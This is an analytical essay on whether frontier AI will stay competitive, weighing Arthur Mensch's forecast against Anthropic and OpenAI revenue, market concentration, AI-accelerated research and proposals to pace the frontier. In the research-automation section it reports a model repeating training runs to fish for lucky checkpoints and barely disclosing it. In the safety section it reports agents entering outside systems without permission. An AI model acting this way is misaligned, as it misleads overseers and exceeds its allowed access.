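In *‘Middle Power Leverage’ is a Trap for Europe's Industrial AI*, Caffarra (2026) objects to relying on American models in factories as well. She calls it dangerous to suggest that Europe can thrive this way, and rejects the idea that it should pay almost any price for access. The case for using foreign models is strongest where a company can easily replace them, which would be hard for a factory that has rebuilt its production around one.

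Most of these disagreements don't weaken the case for more European computing capacity. A hospital needs data centres within reach whether it runs a model from Mistral or from China, and Mensch's high-margin services need them too. The case for a European frontier model is narrower. Mistral spends about €1 billion a year on research and development, which is little compared with the €260 billion, and this gives Europe a fallback and people who know how to train models. Matching Anthropic would cost far more, and only some users would need the resulting model.

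Public money may arrive too late for Mensch's two-year deadline. The54's *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (2026), an open letter from European scientists and entrepreneurs published on the same day as his essay, warns that anything left out of the EU's 2028–2034 budget will not exist before 2035. That budget begins in January 2028, about four months before the deadline.

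## Revenue and capital at OpenAI and Anthropic

Private investors have moved faster than the EU. On 18 November 2026, Anthropic raised $81 billion in its initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public. That is more than three times the €20 billion the European Commission wanted for its gigafactory fund. Two companies collect most of the revenue traceable to models, which is the strongest market evidence against Mensch's expectation that no one or two models will dominate AI.

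When Nolan profiled Mensch in August, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion, OpenAI at $852 billion and Mistral at about $23 billion. All three figures are out of date. Anthropic's IPO price of $83 a share valued the company at $1.5 trillion (Krudy, 2026, *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut*), and the shares rose 17 per cent on their first day of trading (The Irish Times, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing*). OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion in early November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*).

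Revenue has grown even faster. The August profile put Anthropic's run rate at $47 billion, a figure that Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* dates to late May. Sacra's investor profile, *Anthropic*, estimates that the run rate had reached about $80 billion by the end of October. OpenAI ended November at $50 billion, according to Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026).

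| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valuation in August | $965 billion | $852 billion | about $23 billion |
| Latest valuation | $1.5 trillion | $1.25 trillion | about $24 billion |
| Revenue, July to September | $17.0 billion | $10 billion | – |
| Latest run rate | about $80 billion | $50 billion | $1 billion (target for December) |
| Operating loss, July to September | $0.6 billion | $13.5 billion | – |

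Anthropic was worth about 40 times as much as Mistral in August and about 60 times as much after Anthropic's IPO. These prices don't necessarily mean that investors have picked the winners, because two very different beliefs could produce them. Suppose investors think that one company will take the whole market and be worth $3 trillion. If they give Anthropic a 50 per cent chance of being that company and OpenAI a 40 per cent chance, they should pay $1.5 trillion for Anthropic and $1.2 trillion for OpenAI. They might pay the same if they were sure that the two would share the market. Both beliefs count against Mensch's argument, because investors who hold either one expect very few winners.

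### Users and paying customers

OpenAI said in September that 1.2 billion people use its products every week. Google's Gemini app has more than 1 billion users a month, according to Sacra. A monthly figure is easier to reach because it includes people who open the app only once that month. Many people use both, so adding the two numbers would count them twice.

Anthropic earns more than OpenAI from far fewer people. In the year to September, about 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000. They provided $26.1 billion, or 74 per cent of its revenue, an average of $2.2 million each. Roughly 40 million smaller customers provided the remaining $9 billion, or about $230 each. OpenAI's third-quarter revenue of $10 billion comes to about $8 per weekly user, even counting everything companies paid it.

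A few thousand companies writing software are therefore worth more than a billion people asking a chatbot for recipes. OpenAI seems to agree. Landymore (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* that the company's president said in November that businesses now provide most of its revenue. OpenAI and Google are ahead if winning means having the most users, but Anthropic is ahead on customer spending. The rest of this case is mostly about spending because it pays for new models.

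### How concentrated the revenue is

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squared market shares of every seller. If company *i* has a share of *s* per cent, the index is

H = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding up the squares of companies' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000, and ten equal companies score 1,000. Squaring gives large companies extra weight, so a company with 40 per cent of the market adds 1,600 points, while four companies with 10 per cent each add only 400 in total. In their 2023 merger guidelines, the US competition authorities classed markets scoring above 1,800 as highly concentrated.

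The best available figures for AI cover revenue from July to September 2026, from sales of both models and products built on them, such as ChatGPT subscriptions. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) puts Anthropic's revenue at $17.0 billion, and *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) puts OpenAI's at $10 billion. If these were the only sellers, their shares would be 63 and 37 per cent and the index would be about 5,330. But an index for two sellers can't fall below 5,000, so leaving out all other sellers largely determines the result.

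The figures for other companies are partly guesswork. Google's income from Gemini is hard to separate from what it earns from search, phones and cloud computing, so the table tries two invented figures. For open-weight developers, including Mistral and most of the Chinese ones, it uses 4 per cent of revenue, a share derived from research that Brookings cites, and splits it equally between five companies. That probably misses much of what Chinese companies earn at home, so the last row deliberately favours Mensch's argument by giving ten other companies a combined $15 billion a quarter.

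| Sellers included | Index | Share of Anthropic and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and OpenAI, by quarterly revenue | 5,330 | 100% |
| Anthropic and OpenAI, by run rate | 5,270 | 100% |
| Plus Google at $5 billion, and five others with 4% | 3,730 | 81% |
| Plus Google at $10 billion, and five others with 4% | 3,300 | 70% |
| Plus Google at $10 billion, and ten others with $15 billion | 1,890 | 52% |

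Even the last row is above 1,800, so the market is highly concentrated under any plausible guess about Google. Only a very large hidden Chinese market would change that.

Run rates are a poor basis for this calculation, although here they give nearly the same answer. Landymore explains that OpenAI calculates its run rate by combining income from current subscriptions with a projection of how much customers will use its products over a year. In October it reported a run rate of about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. Four times third-quarter revenue is $40 billion for OpenAI and $68 billion for Anthropic, whose run rate was $65 billion in July. A fast-growing company should have a run rate above its recent annualized revenue, but the comparison between the two companies still depends on how each makes its projection.

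According to *Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Anthropic counts the full price as revenue when a customer buys Claude through a cloud company's marketplace. A company that reports net would leave out the cloud company's cut. If a third of Anthropic's sales went through clouds that kept a fifth of the price, net reporting would lower its quarterly revenue to about $15.9 billion and the index in the first row by fewer than 100 points. The accounting difference could explain Anthropic's lead over OpenAI only if the clouds handled nearly all of Anthropic's sales and kept a very large cut.

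The index also doesn't show which company is in the lead. In 2025 OpenAI had revenue of $13.1 billion and Anthropic $4.6 billion, so OpenAI had 74 per cent of their combined revenue. By the summer of 2026 Anthropic had 63 per cent. This reversal is the strongest support for Mensch's argument in these figures, because OpenAI lost a large lead in less than a year, even though the two companies together held most of the market in both years.

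### Whether Anthropic sells a commodity

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was twelve times what it had been a year earlier. If models are interchangeable, as Mensch says, it is hard to see why customers gave Anthropic so much of their new spending when they could have bought an equivalent model from OpenAI, or from Mistral at a fraction of the price.

Fast growth alone doesn't refute Mensch, since an oil company can also grow quickly when demand for oil jumps. A better test is how far the price exceeds the cost of supplying one more customer, because competition between rivals selling the same thing should push the price down towards that cost. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 and spent $2.4 billion on serving its customers, which is a gross margin of 85 per cent. The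 title of Palazzolo's *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* is right on the narrow question of whether customers treat Claude as a commodity, since a margin that high suggests they don't.

The chip shortage could explain some of the margin, but it should raise everyone's prices. Mistral still charges about a nineteenth of what Anthropic does for output from its best model. Part of that difference may come from the extra computing a stronger model needs, and the rest looks like a premium for quality.

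Mensch could reply that Anthropic's customers are paying for a product such as Claude Code, which can read a company's software, edit it, run the tests and try again. A customer might stay for those tools even if the model underneath were replaceable. This reply fits his view that the model is becoming free, but it's difficult to check because Anthropic reports its revenue by how customers pay. In the first nine months of 2026, usage fees made up 79 per cent of revenue and subscriptions 21 per cent, but the usage fees cover both Claude Code and other companies' software that runs on Claude.

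Cursor, a rival to Claude Code, is a partial test of Mensch's reply. According to Sacra, its Composer 2.5 is built on Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. If tools like Cursor keep their customers after changing models, his reply is a good one. But it wouldn't restore his original forecast, because a company that dominates coding through its product has still won most of the market, and a rival with an equally good model would have to build the product too.

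His better reply is that the 85 per cent margin leaves out the cost of developing models. By Sacra's figures, Anthropic spent about $8.9 billion on compute in the first half, most of it on things other than serving customers. If competition had halved Anthropic's prices and customers had used the same amount, its gross margin would still have been high, at about 70 per cent. But its revenue would have been $8.1 billion, less than the compute bill alone. Anthropic doesn't face commodity prices today, but it could not survive them without cutting its research.

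Anthropic's third quarter shows how easily extra costs can erase its profit. Revenue rose by 47 per cent, but an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became a loss of $567 million. According to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026), the company blamed $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching its employees' donations. Without the donation charges, it would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. Nearly all of the $23.3 billion net loss came from a rise in the value of notes that convert into Anthropic's shares, so it is much less alarming than its size suggests. Operations generated $6.6 billion in cash in the first nine months of the year.

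OpenAI is in a much worse position than Anthropic. It lost $13.5 billion on operations in the third quarter, or $10.9 billion on the adjusted measure it gave investors, and spent more than two dollars for every dollar it earned. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, reports that OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025 and that close to half of it went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute. If winning means taking most of the profit, neither laboratory has won, and the companies that rent computers to them have done better than either.

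### What favours large sellers

Training a model costs the same whether ten companies use it or ten thousand. Suppose two laboratories each spend $6 billion a year on training, and serving customers costs each of them 15 per cent of revenue at current prices. The larger sells $40 billion of tokens a year and makes a profit of $28 billion. The smaller sells $8 billion and makes $0.8 billion. If both halve their prices and sell the same number of tokens as before, the larger still makes $8 billion, while the smaller loses $3.2 billion. The larger company can therefore win a price war, even though the lower prices reduce both companies' profits.

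Anthropic has benefited from scale. In the first nine months of 2025, it spent $1.72 on compute for every dollar of revenue. A year later it spent 57 cents, even though its total compute spending had more than quadrupled to $18.8 billion.

A growing market may not let more companies pay for training. In *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (1991), the economist John Sutton explained that when buyers care about quality and quality depends on spending, the leaders respond to a larger market by spending more, which raises the cost of keeping up. AI fits this description well. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic spends as much on compute in eleven days as Mistral spends on research and development in a year.

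Distribution also helps large companies. Google can put Gemini into its search engine, Chrome browser and Android phones, where people will come across it without looking for it. Anthropic has no comparable phone or browser, and sells Claude partly through the cloud services of Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which many companies already use. The accounting firm Deloitte has made Claude available to more than 470,000 employees. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* predicts that Anthropic could use money from the IPO to buy software companies, build Claude into their products and exclude other models from them.

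Competition authorities have worried about these connections for years. In 2024 Britain's Competition and Markets Authority counted more than 90 partnerships and investments involving the same few technology companies, and warned that these deals could strengthen the companies' existing power. Google, for example, owns part of Anthropic, sells Claude beside Gemini, and expects at least $121 billion from Anthropic for computing, so it recovers some of the money when a customer leaves Gemini for Claude.

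A large company may also learn more from its users, since each request can show what the model does badly. The most popular model could then improve fastest and become more popular still, but the evidence for this is weak. ChatGPT has had by far the most users since 2022, so if usage were decisive, OpenAI should have kept its lead in revenue. It lost that lead to Anthropic, which has a small fraction of its audience. Anthropic's users may provide more useful feedback, because a programmer's tests show whether an answer worked, but its business contracts mostly rule out training on their work.

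Switching costs are harder to judge. Anthropic reported net revenue retention of about 900 per cent, which means that customers it had a year earlier were spending nine times as much, after subtracting those who left. For most software companies, 120 per cent would be a very good result. Customers who were desperate to leave would not increase their spending this much, but the increase doesn't show that they are trapped, because people also buy more of things they like. Most could probably leave under their contracts. According to Kahn, many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. At the end of September, customers had committed to $13.8 billion of future purchases, less than two and a half months of revenue at the third-quarter rate.

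Anthropic offers cheaper tokens to customers who sign for several years and promise a minimum spend. The total that customers have committed to spend rose by $3 billion in three months. If most large customers accepted, a rival with a better model would have to wait for their contracts to expire.

### What keeps customers moving

Many companies avoid the problem by using several models. Sacra finds they often buy from both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them as new versions come out. Anthropic passed OpenAI in number of business customers for the first time in April, according to figures from the payments company Ramp in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026). Spellbook, which makes software for reviewing contracts, moved much of its spending from Anthropic to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product.

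The companies' quarterly results fit this picture only loosely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blames Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly on a run of unpopular models and on OpenAI's impressive Astra. OpenAI grew by about 50 per cent that quarter, slightly more than Anthropic. Its run rate then stayed flat from September to the end of November, while Anthropic's kept rising. Insiders blamed the disappointing start of GPT-6.2, but that model came out in mid-November and can hardly explain the flat run rate in October. Customers therefore respond to quality, but how strongly is unclear, and so far they have mostly moved between the same two sellers.

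Customers of OpenAI and Anthropic can switch to open-weight models. American hosting companies such as Fireworks run the Chinese model Kimi K3 on computers in the United States and promise to keep no data, which removes two common objections to Chinese AI. Matt Rogers, who runs the household technology company Mill, told Axios that the risk of companies switching to cheaper models was "existential and, frankly, escalating". Some companies have already cut back on Claude because of its cost, according to Forrester.

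The effect is much easier to see in usage than in revenue. On OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many models, OpenAI's cheap GPT-5.6 Luna ranked third by tokens in one week of August and Claude Opus 5 ranked ninth. OpenRouter warns that tokens don't translate directly into spending. A developer can send millions of simple requests to a cheap model and still spend most of the budget on a few hard ones.

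Price cuts have cost Anthropic little so far. They reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, about a tenth of the $6 billion or so that greater use added. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) notes that a price cut reduces the seller's margin unless better hardware or fuller use of the machines offsets it, and that outsiders can't tell from a price list which has happened.

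How OpenAI and Anthropic price their best models should also worry Mensch's customers. When Anthropic cut the output price of its best model from $50 to $40 per million tokens, OpenAI matched the new price. Two petrol stations on the same road often behave like this. Customers gain something from having two sellers, because each has to match the other's cuts. But each also knows the other would match any further cut, which gives both a reason not to cut first.

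### Doubts about returns

Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. It owes $69.8 billion of this in the year from October 2026, slightly more than the $68 billion it would bring in over a year at its third-quarter rate. It must pay much of the total regardless of customer demand. These commitments are the best evidence for Mensch's claim that the laboratories are spending ahead of their returns. They also make the problem he raises of fast-depreciating assets more serious, because a company can't cancel a data centre when a rival matches its model.

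Investors share some of these doubts. Shares in companies tied to AI fell sharply in the autumn, and the Nasdaq Composite, a technology-heavy American index, lost 5.5 per cent on 5 November alone. Reuters attributed that day's fall to worries about financing and returns on AI spending, and to the midterm elections. Anthropic's IPO succeeded two weeks later, despite what *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes as growing concern about an AI bubble. Will Hobbs, chief investment officer at the wealth manager Brooks Macdonald, told Krudy that the price was too high given how little anyone knows about the size of the market and the company's "moats", or whatever stops rivals from taking its customers.

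Hobbs's doubt about moats is close to Mensch's argument, but the fall in share prices is not evidence for that argument, because investors can fear that AI will earn too little for everyone and still expect one company to dominate. A crash might even help that company. Anthropic had $147 billion in cash, investments and available credit at the end of September, before the IPO. OpenAI was meanwhile struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, according to a Financial Times report that Landymore cites. If investors stopped providing new money, Google could rely on its other businesses, and Anthropic could rely on its reserves for a while. OpenAI would have to cut its spending first, and Mistral, which needs long contracts before it can borrow, would find it harder to build anything.

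## AI that speeds up AI research

Anthropic's huge spending commitments look reckless if rivals can match each new model within months, but they would look much better if each model helped to build the next one. The laboratory with the best model could then improve it faster than anyone else, and a small lead might grow until nobody could catch up. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, or an intelligence explosion if they expect it to accelerate uncontrollably. It would prove Mensch's forecast wrong in almost every sense, because one company could end up with the best model, most of the customers and most of the profit.

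### How a small lead could grow

Suppose a follower is six months behind the leader and both improve at the same pace. AI then starts helping the leader with its research, and the leader improves seven times faster. Six months later the follower reaches the point where the leader sped up, but the leader has since made as much progress as 42 months would have brought at the old pace. The follower is still six months behind by the calendar, but it now has seven times as much progress to make up.

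The gap then depends on the follower's pace. If the leader gains *a* units a month and the follower gains *b*, the gap after *t* months is 6 + (*a* − *b*) × *t*. The table shows the gap in units, with the leader always gaining seven a month.

| Follower's pace | Gap after 6 months | Gap after 12 months | Calendar lag after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at the old pace | 42 | 78 | 11 months |
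| Rises at once to half the leader's | 27 | 48 | 7 months |
| Rises to the leader's, six months late | 42 | 42 | 6 months |
| Rises to the leader's at once | 6 | 6 | 26 days |

The lead keeps growing only if the follower stays slower. A follower that gets the same speed-up at the same time ends up less than a month behind, which would support Mensch's argument.

The example assumes that the leader's pace jumps once and then stays constant, and that the follower learns nothing from the leader. If every improvement speeds up research further, the gap can grow without limit even when the follower is always exactly six months late. A leader whose ability doubles every six months would always be twice as good as that follower, so its lead would keep growing as both improve. If good ideas become harder to find, the leader slows down first and the follower closes in, and copying the leader also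 helps the follower.

Mensch objects that a runaway process assumes no friction, and research has obvious sources of it, such as waiting for experiments to finish. Suppose a project takes eight months of thinking and programming and four months of waiting for experiments. If AI makes the thinking and programming ten times faster, the project takes 4.8 months instead of 12, which is 2.5 times faster. Even if that work took no time at all, research would only go three times faster. To make research seven times faster, AI would also have to learn more from fewer experiments.

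But this friction is worse for small laboratories, which is why Stuart Russell stressed compute when he spoke to Nolan. Suppose one idea in 50 works, and each test needs 1,000 processors for a week. A laboratory with 4,000 processors to spare finds a working idea about every 12 weeks, while one with 100,000 finds two a week. If AI gives both of them a thousand new ideas a day, the small one gains almost nothing, because it already had more ideas than it could test. It would gain more from an AI that could predict which ideas were worth testing.

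The leaders also have the accumulated training techniques that Russell mentioned, but followers get some of those gains for free. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models using each year's public methods and data sets from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times more efficient. The two effects were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times more efficient, nearly doubling efficiency every year. However, Patel and Han think the newer methods are valuable mainly because they make much larger training runs possible, and that is little use to a company that can't pay for such runs.

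### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

The figure of seven comes from OpenAI's own data. On 22 November 2026 its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published a record of how well the company's models predict text. Models first learn to do this in pretraining, when they practise guessing the next token in an enormous body of text, and pretraining loss measures how badly they guess. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The tester gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability *p* that it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm. The loss is the average over all *N* tokens in the test:

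loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N

A model that gives the right token a 50 per cent probability scores 0.69 on that token, and one that gives it 58 per cent scores 0.54. OpenAI tested its models on code from its own software, which it had kept out of their training.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). The typical probability that a model gave to the right token rose by about 2 per cent a year before the change and by 17 per cent a year afterwards.

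That is a large change in prediction, but it doesn't show that ability improved seven times faster, let alone that OpenAI's market power did. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model tries tasks and gets rewards for good results. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for ability, a gap due largely to reinforcement learning.

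The opposite seems to have happened in 2026. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers tried on 5 December to explain why OpenAI's loss had broken from its old trend when two indices of ability had not. They hypothesize that models differ in how much they benefit from writing more tokens before they answer. Whatever the reason, the fact that the ability indices did not break from their trends is a good argument against putting seven into the table above.

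The record also has technical problems. OpenAI admits that the test used little data, and the company may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) doubts this but thinks it is possible.

Even if the measurements are right, AI may not have caused the acceleration. gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In gw's account, when OpenAI solved the problem in early 2026, it benefited all at once from two years of ordinary human research and a stock of unused compute. By METR's lines, loss fell by about 0.16 between February 2024 and November 2026. Averaged over that period, the fall is 0.059 a year,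 or 2.7 times the old rate. If gw is right, much of the sevenfold jump is delayed progress. Such a backlog would run out, so gw's explanation will look weak if loss keeps falling this fast through 2027.

The history of the two leading laboratories also suggests that techniques spread. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, the blogger nostalgebraist compares them on Epoch AI's index of ability. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Anthropic's models began improving faster only in late 2025, by about the same factor, and the company then caught up. Anthropic resembles the follower in the table that gets the speed-up late, but it did better because it was improving slightly faster than OpenAI before either sped up. This example strongly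 supports Mensch's argument, though Anthropic could afford almost as much compute as OpenAI.

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* compared eight possible curves of progress, including one that reaches infinity on a particular date. Two straight lines predicted new results best, one for reasoning models and one for other models, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves also did well, so the comparison doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. The speed-up appeared in measures built largely on mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers. AI research involves a lot of programming, but a computer can't easily check whether a research idea is worth six months of work.

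### What AI can do for AI researchers

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) offers a more direct test. In this pilot study, people had eight hours to make a training program run faster, and METR randomly gave each of them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times faster. This advantage could compound, but it was measured on only one task, which had an easily measured goal. Both groups also had AI, so the study doesn't show how much either model helped compared with none.

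AI does much worse when it has to come up with the idea. In October Epoch AI reported an experiment in which models had to invent a training technique without human help or internet access. It gave each model 3,000 hours of processor time and compared the results with a technique from a recent human paper that the models had never seen. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, put the gain from GPT-5.6 Sol's technique at 15 per cent of the gain from the human technique. Fable 5's technique brought no improvement.

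The details make the result look worse. Sol's method seems to have copied earlier techniques, and it scored 35 per cent before Epoch adjusted for how much the method slowed training. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model being trained), but mentioned them only in passing in its final report. A laboratory that automated its research with these models would need people to check everything, which would use up some of the time saved.

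Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, had probably seen the human paper in training but still did not fully match it, which suggests that carrying out an idea is also hard for them. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the two best models in November on Epoch's real work. Neither met Epoch's standard for its own employees.

AI could still become good at research within a year. Owen and Bye call progress exceptionally fast and say that models from a year earlier would have scored far worse. METR also reported in November that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). A lead could also start to compound before AI can invent anything, if AI makes the leader's human researchers much faster than everyone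 else's.

Forecasts differ widely. Pachocki thinks a burst of advances in training methods, partly due to AI, could come as early as 2027. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, write in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that it is plausible that pretraining is already good enough for later stages of training alone to produce an AI better than any human AI researcher. That AI could then build still better ones. Owen and Bye conclude that AI is far from automating its own development. nostalgebraist suspects that the apparent speedup from AI at Anthropic is only the gains from reinforcement learning reaching the company a year late.

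Most of this disagreement is about what caused the recent acceleration. If AI's help with research caused it, better AI should speed up progress further, but if the cause was a new training method or a backlog of ideas, the acceleration should fade once every laboratory has used them. The evidence so far fits the second explanation better, though it comes mostly from models the public can use.

### Models that outsiders can't test

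Public rankings may understate the leaders' advantage, because laboratories have stronger models they have not released. OpenAI's loss record included an unreleased model, and Mowshowitz notes a further gap between that model and GPT-6.2. Cotra and Denain left it out of their calculation. In September OpenAI cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it did not meet the company's safety standards. Astra never appeared in the rankings, but OpenAI kept whatever it had learned from building it.

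Suppose a leader uses each model internally for two months before releasing it. A follower that matches the public model six months after its release is then eight months behind. If the leader is improving at seven times the old pace, it makes 14 months of progress at the old pace in those two months. But followers also finish their models before releasing them, so the rankings understate the leader's advantage only if it waits longer than they do.

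There is a little evidence about the size of the gap at Anthropic. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) used a METR chart of the company's public and unreleased models to compare two unreleased models with public ones from the same dates. The differences were about 1.6 points, or three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent rate. But dprkay thinks each pair is two versions of the same model. If so, the comparison is little help in estimating how far ahead an entirely new model would be.

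Keeping a model secret also prevents distillation and stops a follower's engineers from using the model to write their own software. But the leader can't sell a model it keeps secret. Anthropic owes so much for compute that it would struggle to keep its best models to itself for long unless they saved it a great deal of money on research.

### Mensch on general intelligence and slowing down

Mensch has doubted the most ambitious forecasts for years. In 2024 he told the New York Times that talk of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does tasks at least as well as people, was "about creating God". He added, "I'm a strong atheist. So I don't believe in AGI." Hogg (2024), in *Millennial boss of French OpenAI challenger says tech CEOs’ obsession with AI*, noted that Mensch was also asking Europe for light regulation, which is easier to justify if AI will never be very dangerous.

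The comparison with God is a poor argument, because one can think a machine could do a researcher's job without believing in anything supernatural. Mensch's later objection to the singularity, that it ignores friction, is much better. A compounding lead also doesn't require general intelligence, since an AI that could only improve other AIs would be enough.

In his most recent remarks, a CNBC interview on 29 September 2026, Mensch called the American laboratories' lead "not extremely large" and said he expected Mistral's next-generation model to close the gap "very significantly". He may have meant Large 4, which Mistral previewed a week later, but that model still left a wide gap.

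In the same interview he said that the American debate about AI safety had been "a cover for the negligence of some of our competitors". Mistral had no plans to slow down. *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) lists some of the incidents behind the debate. OpenAI had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra the day before the interview, and earlier that month one of its agents had entered an Australian government website without permission. In July Anthropic had described three tests in which its models reached the internet and got into the real systems of other organisations.

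These incidents partly support the charge of negligence. Mensch's answer is to contain AI agents, because a model with many tools can "do things that you do not expect". Containment is sensible, and Mistral supplies its customers with systems for monitoring agents. But negligence doesn't make the worry about safety unfounded, because a company that can't contain its present models has even more reason not to build stronger ones quickly.

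The case for slowing down is that safety work needs time to catch up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer. He fears that people will lose control of AI systems, that criminals will use them for cyberattacks or biological weapons, and that AI will disrupt the economy. In July, more than a thousand employees of AI companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that automated research could take AI beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing that research, because each company is under pressure not to slow down alone.

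Mistral is far behind, so its refusal to slow down adds only a little to that pressure, but it would add more if Mistral caught up. Anthropic can withdraw a closed model that turns out to be dangerous, as it briefly did with Fable 5, but Mistral can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Mensch plans to build frontier models and publish them, so he needs a way to deal with this problem, and better monitoring for his own customers doesn't solve it.

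Rivals also have commercial reasons to welcome or oppose a slowdown. David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, told technology companies to "stop pretending the motivation to slow down is purely altruistic". A leading company might like rules that make it harder for others to catch up. Mensch benefits if the leading companies stop and his company continues.

### Whether pauses by the leaders help followers

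Anthropic has since taken some steps on its own. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, notes that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods while a training run is delayed, so a run that starts in January should produce a better model than the same run would have produced in November. The delay should therefore help rivals less than a complete six-week halt, which would cut a follower's gap from six months to about four and a half. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), the AI Futures Project estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three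 days. The estimate does not measure Anthropic's lead over its rivals, but it suggests that Mistral has gained very little ground. Even at seven times the old pace, three days of progress would equal only three weeks at the old pace.

A later launch could still cost Anthropic some sales. Mistral, OpenAI and Google all get at least six more weeks to compete with Fable 5.2 instead of its successor. Customers tired of waiting for the best model will probably try OpenAI's or Google's models before Mistral's.

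The waiting period could have a larger effect, because it applies to every new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested it in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In the model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. The delays are short because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds 14 days absurdly inadequate for safety. But a 126-day delay could matter for competition, because if the law applied only to the leaders, a follower six months behind could make up about four of those months, provided it kept its own pace.

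Pauses also give ideas time to spread. Larsen and colleagues warn that a laboratory may keep making discoveries during a pause and store them up without using them. Someone may leak or steal these discoveries, which would help followers. If nobody does, the laboratory can use them all when the pause ends and quickly return to roughly where it would have been without the pause. A follower that had caught up during the pause could then fall behind within months.

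A limit on everyone would help followers more. Pachocki has proposed that developers agree not to train models below a certain loss until they can understand and monitor AI better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), responded by publishing his company's loss curve, but pointed out that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, which laboratories could still use to improve their models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates from open-weight models that ability would still rise about half as fast as usual if loss were held constant, though he isn't sure that this applies to the leading closed models. If it does, a follower six months behind that could still improve at full speed would catch up in a year.

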